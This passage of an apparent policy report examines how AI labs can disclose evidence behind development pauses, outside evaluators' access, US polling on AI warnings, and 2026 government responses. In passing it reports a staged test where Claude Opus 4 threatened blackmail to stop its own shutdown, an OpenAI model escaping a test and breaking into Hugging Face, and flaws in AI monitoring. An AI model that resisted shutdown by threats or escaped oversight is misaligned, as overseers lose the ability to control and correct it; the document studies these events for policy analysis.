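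Anthropic's November delay scores best, mainly because the company was near the front of the field and proposed rules that would restrict it. It gets only partial credit for the rules because it is voluntarily waiting 14 days but wants the industry to wait 60 to 90. METR's staff spent August to October inside Anthropic, but they published an estimate of how fast its AI was improving, which doesn't confirm the delay. Anthropic had released no new frontier model by early December, though only a few days had passed since the announcement. It had also released two models three weeks before the announcement, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

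How much Anthropic gave up is in dispute. Amodei considers the six-week pretraining delay a large sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By the same model, the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. The wait would then be the larger sacrifice, although it received less attention.

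An earlier decision may have set Anthropic back more than either. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back Mythos for four months for safety reasons. Amodei has said the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. Rivals could take advantage of that time, and outsiders could confirm the software flaws Mythos found. But Anthropic continued to develop its models, and Amodei described the loss publicly only in October, when he was defending the company's record.

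## Showing the evidence without spreading the danger

A lab that pauses because of something it has found must decide how much of the finding to show. If it shows nothing, outsiders have to rely on its judgement, and any doubts about that judgement limit how worried they can reasonably be, however much the lab gave up by pausing. Showing everything may teach someone how to cause the harm the lab fears, give away trade secrets, or reveal to rivals what they could achieve by carrying on.

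### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a well-prepared person can work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which of many publicly known possibilities is the most potent, which saves an attacker a long search. Bostrom also classified hazards by their effects. Information can strengthen an enemy or a competitor who means no harm, as when a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property.

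The table applies these ideas to three findings that might lead a lab to pause.

| Finding | What is risky to publish | How long the risk lasts | What the lab can usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can help someone make a weapon | The model's answers, and which approach worked best | Possibly decades | Who ran the tests, how, and the overall result |
| A model finds a flaw in widely used software | Where the flaw is and how to exploit it | Until users install a fix | The number and severity of flaws now, the details later |
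| A model deceives its developer or escapes a test | Gaps in the lab's monitoring, and its training methods | Until the lab closes the gaps; longer for trade secrets | Most of what the model did, and in what circumstances |

Evidence of misbehaviour is usually the easiest kind to publish. Knowing that a model lied to its developers doesn't help anyone make a weapon, whereas a record of the model's advice on making one might.

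Even a bare announcement of a pause can be dangerous. Bostrom points out that just showing something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. A lab that says it stopped because its model had a particular capability tells every rival that the capability is achievable. A vague announcement can also be dangerous, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and look harder for it.

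But a lab that keeps developing AI also leaks information. Bostrom considers a country that can keep its weapons secret for at most about one generation of technology. Developing new generations faster may only speed up both sides. If AI methods leak in a similar way, rivals would eventually have learned some of what a lab reveals by explaining its pause, even if the lab had kept going.

### Telling officials in private

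A confidential briefing to a government carries the least risk of spreading dangerous information. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, a May 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that if a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and government officials must hear of it immediately. They can start preparing defences without the public learning any details.

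Officials can judge the evidence better if they can test the model themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't use them. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. CAISI would have reached the wrong conclusion if it had only had time for a first look. OpenAI fixed the flaws before publishing the findings.

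A private briefing could lead an agency to act under powers it already has, but it is a weak basis for a new law, which needs votes. The public would learn at most that the briefing took place. Legislators without access to the evidence would have to take officials' word for it, and sceptics could suspect that the company had chosen what to show.

### Letting chosen reviewers see it

A lab can also show confidential evidence to outside experts and let them publish their opinion of it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and judged the redactions partly by their scope and by whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

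METR later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. For its first review, published in May, METR saw five passages missing from the assessment's public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, 2026). In that first review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other objections, METR thought a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

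This public disagreement makes METR's approval stronger evidence. Suppose an observer sees a 40 per cent chance that a lab's evidence is sound. If a reviewer approves sound evidence 90 per cent of the time and unsound evidence 80 per cent of the time, approval raises that chance only to 43 per cent. If the reviewer instead approves unsound evidence only 20 per cent of the time, approval raises the chance to 75 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a lab that wants people to believe its reasons for pausing should choose a reviewer who has criticised it before.

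Reviewers also need enough time. In August 2026 OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in alongside an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers at first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident.

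OpenAI also changed the final report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. The disclosure was still more convincing than a statement from OpenAI alone, because Hugging Face could check it against its own records. But readers had little protection against errors or omissions in material that only OpenAI held.

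Giving reviewers access also creates risks. In its August post, Anthropic said that outside cybersecurity evaluators and some early partners work with models whose safeguards it has reduced, because the normal safeguards would interfere with measuring what a model can do. Each additional reviewer with this access creates another opportunity for a dangerous model to be misused or to escape.

### Evaluators inside the company

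An embedded evaluator can look for evidence that a company didn't think, or didn't want, to hand over. METR and Redwood tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose its redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether anything important was missing.

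In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages AI companies to use outside auditors or evaluators.

Negotiations over publication were harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposals included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full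 text of reports.

The table compares three of the agreements that followed. Apollo Research and Transluce are research organisations that test AI models for safety risks.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November | 16 November |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI picks the staff they may talk to, and may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or feasibility | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
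| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms, the closest to an employee's, as the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, the subject where careless publication could do the most harm. Anthropic has presented this control as a stage in getting to know a new evaluator and says it may later give SecureBio more freedom.

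According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, so they can have an effect even while keeping most of their findings confidential. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order changes, so its influence depends on what it can publish and whether people believe it.

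People may doubt evaluators who have other business with the company. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess. METR avoids part of this problem because it accepts no payment for its work, according to its *Featured Research* page, although AI companies have given it free access to their models.

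OpenAI's agreements drew heavier criticism. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that their access is nothing like an employee's. They work on short pilots, can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and aren't assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. In OpenAI's defence, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors receive source code, training data and monitoring systems according to what each evaluation needs, and that this is only a first phase.

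A dispute over dismissals may also make staff less willing to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who can talk only to approved or frightened employees is less likely to learn that a pause has an ordinary business explanation.

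For a pause, an assessment's scope may matter more than its depth. Outsiders could not learn from any of the four assessments at OpenAI whether the company had stopped training for the reasons it gave. They might learn this from an assessment with the broader access METR had at Anthropic, even without details of the model's architecture.

### Redacting the dangerous parts

A lab could publish its findings with the dangerous details removed. Virologists and the US government considered this in a dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but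 leave out details that would let others repeat the work.

In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. The pause lasted about a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to pass the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. The advisory board then examined revised versions and changed its recommendation in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

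Redaction failed here partly because some readers legitimately needed what the authors would have left out. An AI company faces the same problem with a weapons-relevant result, since people who screen orders for dangerous materials might need to see the model's output. The company would have to set up a way to share the details with them before it published the redacted version.

The flu researchers defended the value of their work and paused it to give governments time to discuss it. They did not say it was too dangerous to continue, which is the message supporters of an AI pause want to send. An AI lab that gave a similar reason for pausing would gain time for debate, but it would give observers little reason to think the danger was greater than they had supposed.

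Redactions are easier to trust if someone independent has seen the whole document and can object to what is missing, as METR may do under its agreement with Anthropic. Otherwise a company could use the real danger of some details as an excuse to hide embarrassing ones.

### Committing to evidence before revealing it

Anthropic used another method for software flaws. When it introduced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, many of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unfixed. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details and promised to reveal those details once the flaw was fixed. It directed readers to a technical post by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, for the hashes.

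A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. If someone changes a single comma in the document, the string comes out completely different. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find two documents that produce the same string. A company can therefore commit itself to a document without showing it:

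1. It writes down the finding and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of the finding and the number together.
3. When disclosure is safe, it publishes the finding and the number.
4. Anyone can then compute the hash again and check that it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing what the document says. Without it, outsiders who knew that the document named one of 10,000 programs in a standard sentence could hash all 10,000 versions in a moment and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number multiplies the possibilities by about 3.4 × 10^38, making them far too many to try.

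A matching hash proves that the company had the document when it published the hash, but not that the document is true. Until the company reveals the document, the hash proves nothing, because it could be the hash of any file. A company could also publish hashes of a hundred different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To prevent this, it could number its hashes and promise to reveal all the documents behind them by a fixed date.

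A lab could use the same method for a pause. If Anthropic had published a hash of its training plan in September and released the plan itself when it announced the November delay, readers could have compared its account with the earlier schedule. The company could likewise commit in advance to its conditions for resuming.

The method works less well for a weapons-relevant result, which the lab may never be able to reveal. But the lab could show the document to a trusted reviewer, who would recompute the hash and confirm that the contents supported the pause. If the lab later showed the document to an official, the official could use the hash to check that it was the one the reviewer had seen.

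### Publishing everything

Full publication can convince people who don't trust the company or its chosen reviewers, because they can examine the evidence themselves and find any faults in it. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The story reached Congress, but most coverage didn't stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly.

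In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many experiments of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. David Sacks took the criticism as confirmation that researchers designed such tests to grab headlines. Defenders replied that extreme scenarios reveal what a model can do, even if they don't show that it would do so in ordinary use. A lab that paused because of results from a staged test should expect the same objection, however openly it published them.

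An incident that nobody staged is harder to dismiss, especially if the victim can confirm it. But critics will still ask whether it was a freak accident or a sign of how the developer trains its models. In July 2026 METR proposed which questions outside investigations of such incidents should answer and what access they might require. Investigators would read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A lab can usually publish what its model did without much danger, but to explain why, it may have to reveal how it trains its models, which is what its rivals would most like to know.

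## Measured effects of earlier AI warnings on opinion and policy

People inside the AI industry have warned the public about their technology many times since 2023, and some gave up far more than others to do so. If giving up more makes a warning more persuasive, those people's warnings should have moved opinion and policy further than the rest. Pollsters have repeated a few questions often enough to allow a rough check, but no more than that, because, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, long-run comparable data on opinion about AI are rare.

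### What the warnings cost

The warnings that took the least effort and commitment were two public statements in 2023. An open letter in March asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and a one-sentence statement in May warned of the risk of extinction from AI. Signing either one took a few minutes and did not commit anyone to stop developing AI.

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 wanted governments to be able to slow their own employers down. The letter, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked for government help in developing "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so its employees hardly defied the company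 by signing and may have risked little.

Three researchers made personal sacrifices when they left their companies. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He gave up a senior post, but he was 75 and near the end of his career. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which put at risk shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He kept the shares because OpenAI dropped the condition after a public outcry. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares became his to keep. Anthropic listed on the stock market two months later, so he may have lost a great deal of money.

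Anthropic probably gave up the most in total when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, since by Amodei's account the decision used up part of the company's lead. Anthropic's shareholders bore most of that loss, whereas Coxon bore his alone.

### Opinion from 2021 to 2025

Two repeated survey questions cover most of these events. The polling firm YouGov asks how concerned Americans are about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives six years of answers to a milder question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited in Pew's surveys and very or somewhat concerned in YouGov's.

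| Date | Pew | YouGov | Warnings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | | |
| December 2022 | 38 | | |
| April 2023 | | 46 | Open letter |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | | Hinton's departure; extinction statement |
| November 2023 | | 43 | |
| August 2024 | 51 | | Kokotajlo's departure |
| November–December 2024 | | 36 | |
| March 2025 | | 37 | |
| June 2025 | 50 | 43 | |
| June 2026 | 52 | | Mythos Preview withheld |

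The largest change is the 14-point rise in Pew's figure between December 2022 and August 2023. Both public statements and Hinton's departure came in those months. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only two weeks before the December survey, also spread during that time, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of using the products.

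YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question on 3 April, after the open letter, so there is no earlier figure to judge the letter's effect against. Hinton's departure and the extinction statement followed within two months. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, concern had fallen by three points.

The April figure could have been too high because the preceding question mentioned the "profound risks to society and humanity" that some people fear from AI. YouGov checked this later in April by changing the wording and order of the questions, and got almost the same result. Concern may have risen in the summer and faded by November, but the polls show no lasting increase.

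Concern then fell further, to 36 per cent, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Wilson wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thought major media had mostly stopped covering extinction risk in the couple of years after the statement. That would fit the polls, but it is his impression rather than a count of articles or searches.

YouGov (2025) found that concern rose from 37 to 43 per cent between March and June 2025. None of the warnings in the table came in those months, although Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control. Concern can therefore rise six points without anyone giving up a job or a product, so a similar rise after a costly warning would not be strong evidence that the warning caused it.

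Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI had no visible effect on public opinion. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 52 per cent the summer before he left and 51 per cent the summer after. He did have a measurable effect on OpenAI, which stopped threatening to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 per cent agreed with the exact wording of the extinction statement. YouGov conducted the poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger regulation. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40 per cent agreed. Nobody had asked voters the same question before May 2023, so the YouGov poll can't show how many of them the signatories persuaded. The phrasing may also have put some people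 off. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that people who rejected the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war might still support action to reduce the risk.

### Opinion after Mythos

Pew's June 2026 survey is the clearest evidence on whether Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview changed public opinion. Pew questioned 3,488 adults eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the restriction and more than three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI had risen by two points in a year, which could easily be chance.

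Another annual survey, by Gallup and Bentley University, shows a larger change. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, about where it had been in 2023 (Gallup, 2026). But opinion was already worsening before Mythos. In polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

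Two YouGov polls come closer to a before-and-after comparison. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the week before the Mythos announcement, and 28 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on their own lives. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens about eight weeks later, in which 35 per cent expected a negative effect. But the share expecting a somewhat positive effect also rose, from 23 to 28 per cent, and a warning about danger is unlikely to make people more optimistic. The polls may have offered different answer options, or undecided people may have moved in both directions.

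The survey behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) has a better design because it mostly re-interviewed the same people, which removes chance differences between samples. Of the 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also taken part in February or March. But the survey still can't separate the effect of Anthropic's restraint from the effect of the model's abilities, because the public learned of both on the same day.

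The effect of Coxon's resignation is even harder to assess. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, about two weeks after he left. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent. That rise was about the same as the margin of error, and in the same weeks OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack and Amodei called for slower development. The effect of the employees' letter is also hard to separate from that of other events, because its signatories released it in the same month as the Hugging Face disclosure.

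The warnings may have affected opinion even though these polls show only small changes. Two polls of 1,000 people each can't reliably detect a change of less than about four points. If a fifth of adults heard about a resignation and a tenth of those became worried as a result, the national figure would rise by two points, which a pollster would probably miss. A complete halt by a major lab would attract more attention than one researcher's resignation, so its effect on opinion might be easier to detect.

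### Agreement without priority

Most Americans already wanted AI development to slow down, which is the opinion a pause is supposed to create. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent agreed that it needed to slow. In a YouGov poll from the week before the Mythos announcement, 75 per cent wanted more regulation. In September 2026, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and 55 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be a good thing. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but a pause would have few opponents left to persuade.

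Few voters rank AI among their top issues. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. Learning that a company sincerely fears extinction too is unlikely to change their ranking.

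Voters express much more urgency when pollsters ask about AI alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, and mandatory safety standards won every forced choice in which they were an option (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Legislators have reason to discount such answers, because the voters they depend on care more about other issues.

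*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a mid-September CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults. Few wanted AI development to stop completely and more wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A pause by one American company would satisfy the wish for slower development but could make it harder for the United States to outpace China.

Democrats are moderately more worried about AI than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

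### Experiments with messages and messengers

Experiments can separate a warning's effect from the effects of other events at the time, because the researcher decides who sees which message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. A lab that paused over loss of control would therefore be relying on the theme with the least appeal. However, warnings about extinction don't seem to reduce concern about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total and found no such reduction.

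The tone of a warning also affects how people respond. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised people's estimates of the risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages did more to increase support for regulation, partly because they made people think regulation would work. A lab that paused development and announced that nobody knows how to make AI safe would send a fearful message with little hope in it.

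There is less evidence on whether the messenger matters. One experiment gave people positive or negative information about AI's effects on the environment and attributed it to either a scientist or a journalist. Negative information increased support for regulation, but the messenger made little difference. Neither messenger had given anything up or had an obvious commercial interest, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a company that sacrifices revenue.

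The most relevant test, though less rigorous, is a series of focus groups of conservatives and liberals run by Engagious, an American message-testing firm, in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. In the first round, they heard the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

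In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had seemed speculative in July now seemed plausible, even to conservatives.

The report gives no sample sizes or scores, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, adding, for example, an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The statements tested also required nothing of the executives, so a script about a real sacrifice might have done better. Still, this is the closest thing to a direct comparison of a warning from AI's builders with an incident, and the incident did much better.

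Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people may support a rule without accepting a lab's reason for pausing. Conservatives were more favourable to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, which suggests that a lab that pauses should ask for specific rules.

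### What governments did

Governments took several steps on AI safety after the public warnings of 2023, without anyone having to stop building AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By November 2023, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments had both announced safety institutes. The warnings were not the only cause, because ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda anyway.

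AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives a more critical account of the European response. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement's words and moments later praised voluntary American rules. Within months, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The version negotiators agreed on that December included duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but they had begun discussing such models before the statement appeared.

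In the United States, the rules with the most legal force for frontier developers did not result from the Mythos decision either. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already require these companies to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of their models' capabilities and risks. The governors of both states signed those laws in 2025. Other state laws address more immediate harms. Texas, for instance, prohibits developing AI that encourages suicide.

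The federal government changed course more visibly after Mythos. According to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), the administration published a legislative blueprint in March 2026 that covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, and would have overridden state laws the administration considered burdensome. By June, the administration had issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models for oversight. Axios credits the Mythos disclosure with pushing the administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argued that the order should have made testing compulsory.

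Abroad, Claudia Plattner's call for a German AI safety institute was only a recommendation and bound nobody.

FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House discussion draft of nearly 270 pages, published two days after the executive order. The draft would give CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, a basis in law and $100 million a year, and would require large developers to report critical safety incidents. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, so the bill could weaken existing rules as well as add new ones.

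On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, House members introduced a separate bill for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The sponsors had taken the proposals from the June draft, written before the disclosure, although the bill's timing suggests a reaction to the incident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, includes all the leading American developers. CNA (2026) reports that officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. Outsiders can check whether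 the companies keep these promises, but the accord has no legal force, so the government can't punish a company for missing a date.

Amodei set out five principles for legislation on 30 November, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The next day, Terry (2026) wrote in the conservative magazine National Review that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic (*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

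Democrats began calling for new restrictions in late November, after the midterm elections but before Amodei's essay. Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon. If Congress acts in 2027, the election will explain it at least as well as the delay does.

The table sets out how far each response binds developers.

| Response | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws on frontier developers | Signed in 2025 | Binding |
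| Call for a German AI safety institute | Spring 2026 | None |
| Executive order on early access to models | June 2026 | A request to developers |
| House drafts on incident reports and audits | June and July 2026 | Binding only if Congress passes them |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Voluntary, with published dates |
| Democratic calls for restrictions | Late November 2026 | None yet |
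| Amodei's five principles | 30 November 2026 | None; Anthropic follows parts voluntarily |

### Whether restraint added anything to the incidents

Several possible influences on governments overlapped in 2026. Anthropic revealed a new capability and withheld the model on the same day. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own agents. By the time the companies signed the Accord, officials had also seen the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay on pacing. With so few events, nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them on what governments did.

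Comparing cases provides limited evidence. The next table sorts them by whether outsiders could see the danger for themselves and whether the company held something back before harm occurred.

| | Company held back first | Company did not hold back first |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could see the danger | Mythos Preview: a change in federal policy, little change in polls | Hugging Face break-in: strong reactions in focus groups, a House bill within days |
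| Outsiders could not see the danger | GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's November delay: accusations of hype and self-interest | Statements of 2023: wide agreement, summits and safety institutes |

Visible danger drew a reaction whether or not a company showed restraint, but restraint alone drew mostly suspicion, though critics judged the November delay within days. The 2023 statements are an exception because they drew a large response without visible danger or restraint, but they appeared while hundreds of millions of people were discovering ChatGPT. The comparison is weak evidence because the cases also differ in date, company and government. It does fit the Engagious result, and it gives no sign that restraint was the main cause of any policy change.

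Restraint may still have helped indirectly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could then confirm from their own systems that the model found serious flaws. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, officials would have had only the company's word. A general release would also have allowed outside confirmation, but it would have given criminals the model too.

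Successful restraint removes some of the evidence that might persuade people. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview and criminals had used it to shut down a hospital network, the demand for regulation would probably have been much stronger. Because Anthropic held the model back, the public saw repaired software and no disaster. A lab that stops early enough to prevent harm should therefore expect a weaker public reaction than one that stops after causing an accident.

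A survey experiment could measure how much a pause adds to an incident's effect on public opinion. Researchers could show one group an account of the Hugging Face break-in and another group the same account with a paragraph saying that the company had stopped all development at great cost. They would need about 1,600 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for a law. Adding two groups, one that reads only about the stop and one that reads neither account, would show whether a pause can persuade people without an incident. A polling firm could run the experiment in a few days at a tiny fraction of the cost of even a short pause, but it would not measure how officials react.

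## When corporate self-restraint has led to binding rules

Earlier industries offer some evidence of how officials react when companies or scientists hold back. In several cases, binding rules followed after they gave up profitable or promising work. But holding back can also make a law less likely.

### How restraint can help a law

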